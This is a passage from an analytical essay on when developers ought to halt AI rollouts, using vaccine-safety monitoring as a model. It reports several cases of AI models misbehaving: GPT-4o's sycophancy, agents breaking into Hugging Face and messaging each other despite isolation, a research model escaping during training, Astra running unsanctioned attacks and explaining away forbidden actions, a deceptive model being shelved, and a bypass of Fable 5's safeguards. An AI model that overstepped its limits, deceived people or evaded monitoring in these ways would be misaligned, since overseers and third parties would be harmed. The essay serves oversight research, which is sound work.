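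A controlled study had already begun on 27 May, when VAERS had only nine reports. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* describes how investigators in 19 states searched hospital records for infants who had had intussusception between November 1998 and June 1999, and found 429. They compared these infants' vaccination records with those of 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospitals. About 17% of the sick infants had received the vaccine, against 13% of the healthy ones. The difference was concentrated in the days just after vaccination, and between 3 and 14 days after the first dose, a vaccinated infant's risk was about 22 times the normal level.

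CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the extra risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants. The 1.5 million doses must have gone to at least 500,000 infants, so the vaccine had probably caused 50 to 100 cases or more by the time VAERS had received reports of 15. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

CDC monitored RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine, through both VAERS reports and active searches of health records in the Vaccine Safety Datalink. The manufacturer also followed 44,000 infants for 30 days after vaccination.

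### Testing complaints as they arrive

A developer that recalculated its complaint ratio every day would add to its risk of a false alarm with each check. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to be applied after every report, to find groups that file more than their share of reports. The analyst needs to know each group's share of users, and chooses the multiple of that share, β, that would be cause for concern. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test flags the group once there is strong evidence that it files more than 20% of the reports.

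One version of the test works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary pot of 1 for each group and, after each report, multiplies it by:

1 + λ(x − βμ)

Here μ is the group's share of users, x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a report from a group with 10% of users multiplies the pot by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 1, so the pot doesn't tend to grow. If the group files 40%, the pot typically passes 290 after about 80 reports. That is the threshold for monitoring 29 groups with a 10% risk of any false flag (29 ÷ 0.1 = 290). The actual test adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

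A flag shows only that a group reports more. To conclude that it suffers more harm, the analyst has to assume a limit on how much more readily its members complain. If the group reports at least β times as often as average, and its members file at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the average user, then the group's risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. If β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 40% above average. The basic test also assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same pool, so an organised campaign of complaints would undermine it.

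Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and went through the reports in order of arrival. In every version of the test, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group flagged, after 34 to 111 reports. The betting version with β = 2 would have flagged them after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, about three months before the FDA added a myocarditis warning to the vaccines' fact sheets. This probably makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 somebody would first have had to pick it out of hundreds of possible side effects.

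Their second dataset, 183,000 refused mortgage applications from 2019, was harder. No one had filed complaints, so the researchers simulated them. The harm they looked for was the refusal of applicants with low debt relative to income, and they monitored 115 groups. The betting test needed 400 to 640 reports on average with β = 1.2, and 4,600 to 16,400 with β = 1.8. A quicker version of the test sometimes made errors. When the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, one setting raised its first flag after 271 reports on average, for groups whose true risk was only 5% above normal.

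The developer could use the same test by treating everyone on the new version as the group. At the first stage of the rollout they are 1% of users, and the test would check whether they file more than, say, 3% of the complaints. People complain about any change, so the developer should check complaint rates for earlier releases that turned out to be harmless. If those drew complaints at 1.5 times the usual rate, a flag at β = 3 would suggest at least twice the usual harm. The method stops working at full release, because a fault that affects everyone equally leaves every group with its normal share of complaints.

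### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a fault of this kind. It affected all of ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, as had the A/B test. But users' approval in the A/B test was a weak check, because OpenAI had trained the model on the same kind of approval. In its fuller account, OpenAI said that the update added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

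OpenAI overruled doubts from expert testers. It hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company also had researchers studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but its launch checks didn't include that work.

Complaints then prompted a rollback, which the ratings had not. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the reversal followed widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's own explanation mentions early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but doesn't include how many people complained or what they complained about.

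Afterwards OpenAI made hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems formal grounds for blocking a launch. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, planned an opt-in early test phase, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users tire of, but it could miss cases where a chatbot persuades someone of a conspiracy, because that person can stay satisfied for a long time.

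### A public system for complaints about AI

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) think OpenAI was lucky that social media served as its complaints system in April 2025. Users found sycophancy easy to demonstrate and often funny, and likes and reposts on X brought the examples together until they were hard to ignore. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines, but at the time of writing Dai and colleagues had seen no OpenAI blog post addressing them, and they suspect this was partly because each account read as one family's story. A fault that affects only a small group, or that isn't funny, could go unnoticed for much longer.

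One proposal is to set up permanent systems in which people report their experiences with a particular AI product, someone analyses the reports together, and certain results lead to action. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run such a system. In one hospital study, clinicians' reports about software that writes up medical appointments suggested that it tended to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, which no individual complaint would have established.

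Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS, whose analysts look for patterns from the start, with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from such a pattern.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge several of their proposal's weaknesses. People may not bother to report, or may try to manipulate the results. A developer that runs its own reporting system can ignore or hide what it finds, while an outside body may run out of money. For ChatGPT, they suggest that users submit conversations with notes, and that OpenAI roll back the model if the reports reveal widespread dangerous behaviour. They don't say how many reports would count as widespread, so this proposal also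 lacks a threshold.

### Harm that users rate highly

Even a well-run complaint system only records harm that somebody notices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, also examined a separate set that users had rated. In that set, users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations that had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

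The researchers then looked at cases in which the harm seemed to have happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and come back to say they regretted it. Those conversations had below-average ratings. Other users had adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. Their conversations had above-average ratings, and most of them continued to hold the beliefs. A complaints system would pick up some of the users who regretted their messages but hardly any of those with false beliefs. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, so the size of the gap in ratings may be different for everyone else.

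### How many users show signs of distress

A developer can look for distress without waiting for complaints. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, a figure Sharma and colleagues cite.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
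|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. Gomez and colleagues applied the 0.07% figure to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts combined, but OpenAI estimated signs of suicidal thoughts separately, at about twice that rate.

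These events are rare, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method could substantially alter its estimates. It has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05%), false flags would make up more than two-thirds of the 0.07%.

Sharma and colleagues used Claude to grade a random week of Claude conversations from December 2025. They found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them (about 1 in 1,300). In a typical case, Claude agreed emphatically with a user who believed that the government or their family was persecuting them. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of a crisis or thoughts of suicide. The researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this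 figure as a minimum because people seldom come back to report what happened.

Claude's grades are only roughly reliable. More than 95% fell within one level of a human reviewer's, but the scale has four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A grader that graded every case "mild" would be within one level of the reviewer on all but the severe cases.

### Why these figures don't show that a model caused harm

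Neither company compared its users with similar people who didn't use the model, so nobody can tell how many of the 560,000 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania anyway. The chatbot may have worsened their condition, improved it or had no effect. A good model could raise the figures, because people in distress might talk more to an assistant that treats them kindly.

A rise in harm signals from one year to the next is hard to attribute to a model. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But they measured this in conversations that users had rated, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer simple mistakes, for example, people have less reason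 to rate ordinary failures, so troubling conversations become a larger share of those rated. The increase was also more gradual than a new model alone would explain, and the researchers don't attribute it to any version. OpenAI expects its own measurement methods to change, so its future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

A staged rollout can provide the missing comparison if the developer randomly assigns users to versions. Distress is also common enough to measure early. Detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.1% of weekly users would take about 200,000 people on each version for a week, according to the sample-size formula for clinical trials. The assistant's new version has 1 million users at the 1% stage.

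Even if users are randomly assigned to versions, those on a warmer new version may reveal more distress without feeling more of it. The developer could check by sending the same short well-being questionnaire to a random sample of users on each version. It would also have to keep some people on the old version for months, because delusions and dependence can take that long to develop.

Another option is to judge the model's replies instead of the user's state. OpenAI had clinicians compare replies to difficult conversations from a new version of GPT-5 and from GPT-4o:

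| Type of conversation | Replies compared | Fall in undesirable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so only a clear difference between two versions would be trustworthy. OpenAI also chose conversations that its models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates in such tests don't represent ordinary use. The tests can show that one version answers worse than another, which is enough to freeze a rollout, but they can't show how many people either version has hurt.

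### Complaints that arrive through courts and regulators

When a user has died, the complaint may come from the family as a lawsuit. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. Two Texas families sued in December, and the company introduced a separate model for teenagers that month. In September 2025 more families sued, one over the death of a 13-year-old girl in November 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they assess their chatbots' effects on children.

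In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for under-18s by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. The halt covered one feature for one group of users, and came 13 months after the first lawsuit and 21 months after the boy's death. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several of the families, so no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

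A lawsuit usually contains much more detail than a complaint form, often including the conversations, and a judge can order the company to hand over its records. But lawsuits are slow and few, lawyers choose which ones to bring, and a single case has no comparison group. A developer can treat lawsuits as a reason to start a controlled comparison immediately, as the CDC did with the first nine reports about RotaShield. In October 2024, Character.AI could have begun comparing teenage users with and without open-ended chat.

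California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in danger or because the software got better at recognising them. The state will need the number of users and some record of changes to the software to tell which.

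## Capability and behaviour findings made after release

Incident counts, misuse reports and complaints mostly come after something has gone wrong. A developer can also learn that a released model is dangerous by examining the model itself. Before anyone is harmed, testers might discover that it can help someone build a weapon or that it takes unauthorised actions.

### Why a finding can be enough

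Developers can reasonably wait for confirmed harm when the harm is small or reversible. Gomez and colleagues' conditions for a pre-harm trigger cover cases where the harm is irreversible, time is short and nobody sees the whole picture. Older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but an industry can't learn that way from an engineered pandemic.

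Under the formula for weighing a false halt against a late one, the developer should halt once it thinks there is about a 0.1% chance of harm if a late halt would do 1,000 times as much damage as a false one. Incident counts can't show whether the chance is that high until far too late. A tester who gets working instructions for a weapon out of the model could raise the estimate well above 0.1% in an afternoon.

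The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how little each party to an incident may know. OpenAI was running the agents but didn't know they had broken into another company, and Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

### What capability thresholds commit a developer to

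Many leading developers publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage the most severe risks. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities a model might gain and the protections the developer must then have. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, of which nine had set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

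OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards even while it is still developing the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's framework use different wording for similar dangers, as their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons illustrate:

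| Developer | What the model could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (novel weapons) | Let a well-funded team manage without one of the few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

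All three companies compare the model with a fixed point in the past, so it doesn't look safer just because a rival has released an equally dangerous model. But rivals' releases still affect the companies' decisions about whether to halt. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

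Anthropic's halting conditions depend on rivals even more. Until February 2026, it had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July version commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If even one of those competitors has weak protections, neither commitment applies.

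Both commitments also cover only "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or whose work has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic discovered that a less capable model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would plan to apply strong protections, but neither commitment would require a halt. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

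Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy but acknowledges that the company had led people to think the promise was binding. The competitive argument is fairly strong for a pause in development, because rivals can use the time to catch up, but weaker for halting a rollout. Returning users to the previous version for three weeks costs revenue, but the company's researchers can keep working.

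Anthropic also had trouble measuring its old thresholds. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026, when it concluded that an unreleased model named Astra might have reached that level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pause development at that point and work out further protections. OpenAI paused some of its work. It also announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It released the model as GPT-6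 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold and described stronger protections. OpenAI may have followed its rule exactly, because the rule requires sufficient safeguards and lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient. By contrast, a drug's manufacturer can't decide that a trial has satisfied a DSMB's boundary.

To measure how vague these documents are, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions such as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say. The scores cover written policies rather than conduct, and Anthropic's predates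 its 2026 rewrite. But a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, so the low marks aren't just the result of an impossible standard.

The law may discourage developers from making precise commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised to withdraw a model within 24 hours of a particular finding, missing that deadline would clearly be a violation it could be fined for.

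### How findings arise after release

Users have months to find ways to get more from a model that testers may have had only weeks to examine. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, so a developer that tested only single attempts would have badly underestimated the danger. New software can also give an unchanged model better tools or a longer memory.

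Outside testers can also find something the developer hadn't. They may start testing before the release but publish afterwards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did with GPT-6 Astra.

After release, someone may find a way around a safeguard, such as training to refuse certain requests or a filter placed in front of the model. Anyone who knows the method can then use an ability the model already had.

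A developer may decide that a model has reached a threshold the developer had previously ruled out. OpenAI reached that conclusion about Astra on 7 August, while the model was still in development. If OpenAI had reached it a month after release, it would have had to choose between halting the rollout and adding new protections while customers were already using the model.

### Safety-case claims as triggers

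A developer can connect these findings to a decision by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual arguments, which are that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that protections would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument may no longer hold if better prompting reveals the ability, the second if a safeguard fails, and the third if the model takes an unauthorised action.

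Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a law based on these claims. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a safety case covering only threats to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the model and require all relevant developers to strengthen their protections. Ortega based the proposal on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also count near misses or early warnings as incidents.

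Suppose the assistant's safety case includes two claims, that the model can't guide a non-expert through exploiting a software flaw and that a filter would block the request if it could. A tester with better tools then gets the model to do it with the filter switched off. The developer would not have to report this under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one, but it would be an incident under Ortega's definition, because a claim in the safety case turned out to be false.

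The definition would also cover trivial events. Somebody will occasionally get past the filter, and each success slightly weakens the claim that it works. Developers would have a reason to write modest claims that are hard to weaken. Ortega's rule requires a report and leaves containment decisions to the agency, so the developer would still need its own rule for a halt. The developer could freeze the rollout when one claim fails and withdraw the version when the remaining claims no longer support the conclusion. In the example, the filter still supports the case after the first finding. If another tester then got past the filter in half of all attempts, the case would have no support left.

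### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 relied on this kind of filter. The company released it alongside Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and at reasoning about biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Fable 5 was public, but classifiers sent any request touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

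According to Perez, someone demonstrated a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued the order barring foreign nationals. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The government did not publish it or disclose a specific national security finding. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

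Besides calling the bypass narrow, Anthropic objected that it was already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The lack of harm is a poor objection to a trigger meant to halt a rollout before harm occurs. The availability of other models is a stronger objection, since a halt prevents little if people can switch. But that objection conflicts with the fixed baselines in the developers' own frameworks, and if every developer relied on it, the danger could keep rising without anyone having to stop.

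Anthropic's best point was that the bypass was narrow. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". A method that works for any request defeats that claim, but a trick that works for only one type of request and can be quickly blocked does not. Outsiders can't tell how broadly this bypass worked because neither side published the evidence.

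Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The government eased its restrictions in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again 19 days after the order. Perez notes that most existing rules on stopping AI neglect how to restore access in steps, based on evidence. The evidence here was limited, though, because a classifier that blocks one known bypass may not block the next. A stronger condition would have required that new testers attack the repaired system for a set period without breaking through.

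Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such process existed. An executive order on frontier AI, signed about a week earlier, didn't specify who could order a halt and expressly did not authorise mandatory approval before release. OpenAI voluntarily delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request in the same month.

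### The Hugging Face intrusion and the pauses that followed

The worry in the Fable 5 case was what people might do with the model, but in the Hugging Face intrusion the models themselves exceeded their instructions. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part alongside a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

OpenAI's first account suggested that a single system had strayed while pursuing its goal. Perez summarises a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The models therefore caused real damage to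 another company while pursuing a goal that nobody would have listed as dangerous.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools.

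OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let each type of work resume once it met stricter controls. Later it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It attributed the slowdown both to the intrusion and to the finding about Astra's hacking ability. These pauses applied to research, and the company's August statement describes no restriction on customers' use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The customer version had safeguards that OpenAI had reduced for the test, which may justify the different treatment.

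OpenAI also wrote a rule that comes close to a complete stopping criterion. Software monitors the most capable models' activity during training and testing, and alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely violation of a critical security boundary that it identifies. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A single unresolved alert is enough, so the rule needs no exposure or comparator. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

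Within about a month, OpenAI had another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, they stopped it at least an hour and three-quarters late. Software had shortened detection from days to minutes, but people still had to decide to stop the run. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quoted the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

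### Conflicting tests of the same models

Testers can look for unauthorised actions without waiting for another escape by giving a model a task in a simulation and recording whether it exceeds its instructions. OpenAI and AISI both ran such tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, but their results conflict.

OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the results as evidence that Astra is the company's "most aligned model". In the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI also described replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation. AISI measured how often the models completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern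 Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported the rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In some runs, Astra kept attacking simulated targets after testers had told it that anything not on a list was off limits. In its reasoning, Astra sometimes identified an action as out of bounds and then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI recorded no such attacks by the earlier GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests.

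Part of the conflict may come from what each tester counted. AISI's figure combines how often a model attempts an attack with how often its attempts succeed. The rates would be almost exactly AISI's if both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. In that case, Astra would be more skilled but no more likely to attempt an attack, though it would still be more dangerous in a situation that prompts an attempt.

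OpenAI's test found zero cases, but if the company ran it 300 times, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* also argues that Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that this kind of awareness limits what its results can establish.

A model's awareness of a test could also distort AISI's result, but in the opposite direction. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might attack a target because it expects no one to be hurt. AISI acknowledged that this could have influenced Astra's behaviour, but maintained that it had still failed to follow its instructions.

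Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's usual safeguards on. AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the 29.2% is closer to how often a customer's agent would do this if the safeguards failed, and doesn't predict the rate in normal use. A developer deciding whether to halt needs the rate with safeguards to judge the present danger and the rate without them to judge how much depends on the safeguards.

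### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its scope and misreporting its work. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Mint reported that Astra was not the model involved in the escape of 20 September.

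Saachi Jain of OpenAI told CBS News that the new version was less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. An agent that keeps trying to get past obstacles will sometimes try to get past deliberate restrictions.

A single overall score could have hidden the problem, because gains in persistence would have offset losses in honesty. OpenAI avoided this by treating scope and honesty as separate requirements. A developer could express such a requirement as a margin, for example that a new version may not exceed its authority in more than 1.5 times as many simulated tasks as the old one. The tests needn't take long. If the old version oversteps in 1% of tasks and the new one in 2%, the sample-size formula gives about 3,100 tasks per version. Measuring a harm that affects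 one in ten million users would have taken hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for doing worse than its predecessor, but it had already released GPT-6 Astra when AISI's figures showed that model doing worse than its own predecessor. OpenAI had reasons to treat the two cases differently, since its own tests had favoured GPT-6 Astra and customers had protections that AISI's testers did not use. But a developer that compares each new version with the last only before release can miss a regression that outsiders find a few weeks later. It would also need a rule for regressions found after release, and the natural one is to freeze access and repeat the outsiders' test with the protections on.

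OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and reward the right behaviour in training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The next version will probably score better, but whether it also behaves better outside the test depends on how closely the training resembles the test.

### Test scores as surrogate endpoints

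All of these scores are surrogate endpoints, so the questions drug regulators ask about surrogates apply to them. A link to harm is plausible, because a model must find software flaws before it can exploit them, and an agent that ignores limits in a simulation may ignore them elsewhere.

There is much less evidence that the scores predict harm in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of OpenAI's tests and also took part in a real intrusion, but OpenAI designed the test around that intrusion, so the match is weak evidence that the test predicts harm. Capability scores also don't measure the other conditions needed for harm. A model's ability to help make a weapon leads to harm only if someone wants the weapon, gets past the safeguards, obtains the materials and avoids the police. Two models with the same score could cause very different amounts of harm, depending on who can use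 them.

Nobody has yet shown that lowering a score lowers the harm, and the same kind of evidence was missing for heart drugs before CAST. OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra on simulated coding tasks comes closest because the tasks came from real work, but the researchers were still counting flags in a simulation. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which could lower a score without making the model safer.

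A developer could collect the missing evidence during its staged rollouts. Before each release, it would run the same tests on the old and new versions. During the 1% stage, it would count each version's confirmed unauthorised actions per thousand hours of agent work, using reviewers who don't know which version they are judging. If the versions that did worse in the tests also did worse in real use, the developer could rely on the tests to halt later rollouts sooner. A company that releases a new version every month would have only twelve comparisons after a year, and several of those would probably involve too few real cases to show a difference.

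## From signal to action: writing the halting rule

A developer can have a reliable harm signal and still leave the model running. To prevent this, a halting rule must specify before the rollout what level of the signal requires action, what the action is, and who takes it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez, a law professor, studied how often anyone interrupted the systems in the AI Incident Database while they were doing harm. Of the 1,480 incidents on file in May 2026, he used 80 to develop written coding instructions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. For each one, the models recorded what interrupted the system, if anything, and whether anybody could have stopped it.

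Nothing interrupted the system in 972 incidents, about 80%. In the other 241, the most common reason for a stop was a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product (76 incidents). Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a cut-off built into the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

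In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In another 506, the technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make its owner use it. In the remaining 126, the technology didn't exist. A written trigger would help most directly with the 340, because the people who could already stop the system would know when they had to.

The technology was missing more often when the harm was physical or the system acted autonomously. This group includes 18 chatbot incidents, mostly involving self-harm or medical advice. The assistant's developer therefore can't assume that software will detect a dangerous conversation in time to end it.

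The 80% figure probably overstates how often dangerous systems keep running. The database depends on public reports, and a developer that halts a model before it hurts anyone will rarely make the news. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already over, although withdrawing the system can still prevent further harm. This distinction is hard to apply. Perez counted Uber's suspension of self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol a few days after one hit a child.

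The two language models gave the same answer in 80% of incidents about what had stopped the system, but in only 60% about whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where their answers matched and changed five. He also classified deepfakes and similar content as a gap in legal authority, though he acknowledges that many of those gaps could be called technical. The finding that people seldom interrupt harmful systems is therefore better supported than the division between legal and technical causes.

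### Four forms of trigger

The simplest trigger is a list of events that require action the first time one happens. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose member states must notify it of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For most other outbreaks, national officials must notify the WHO if at least two of these are true: the event is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

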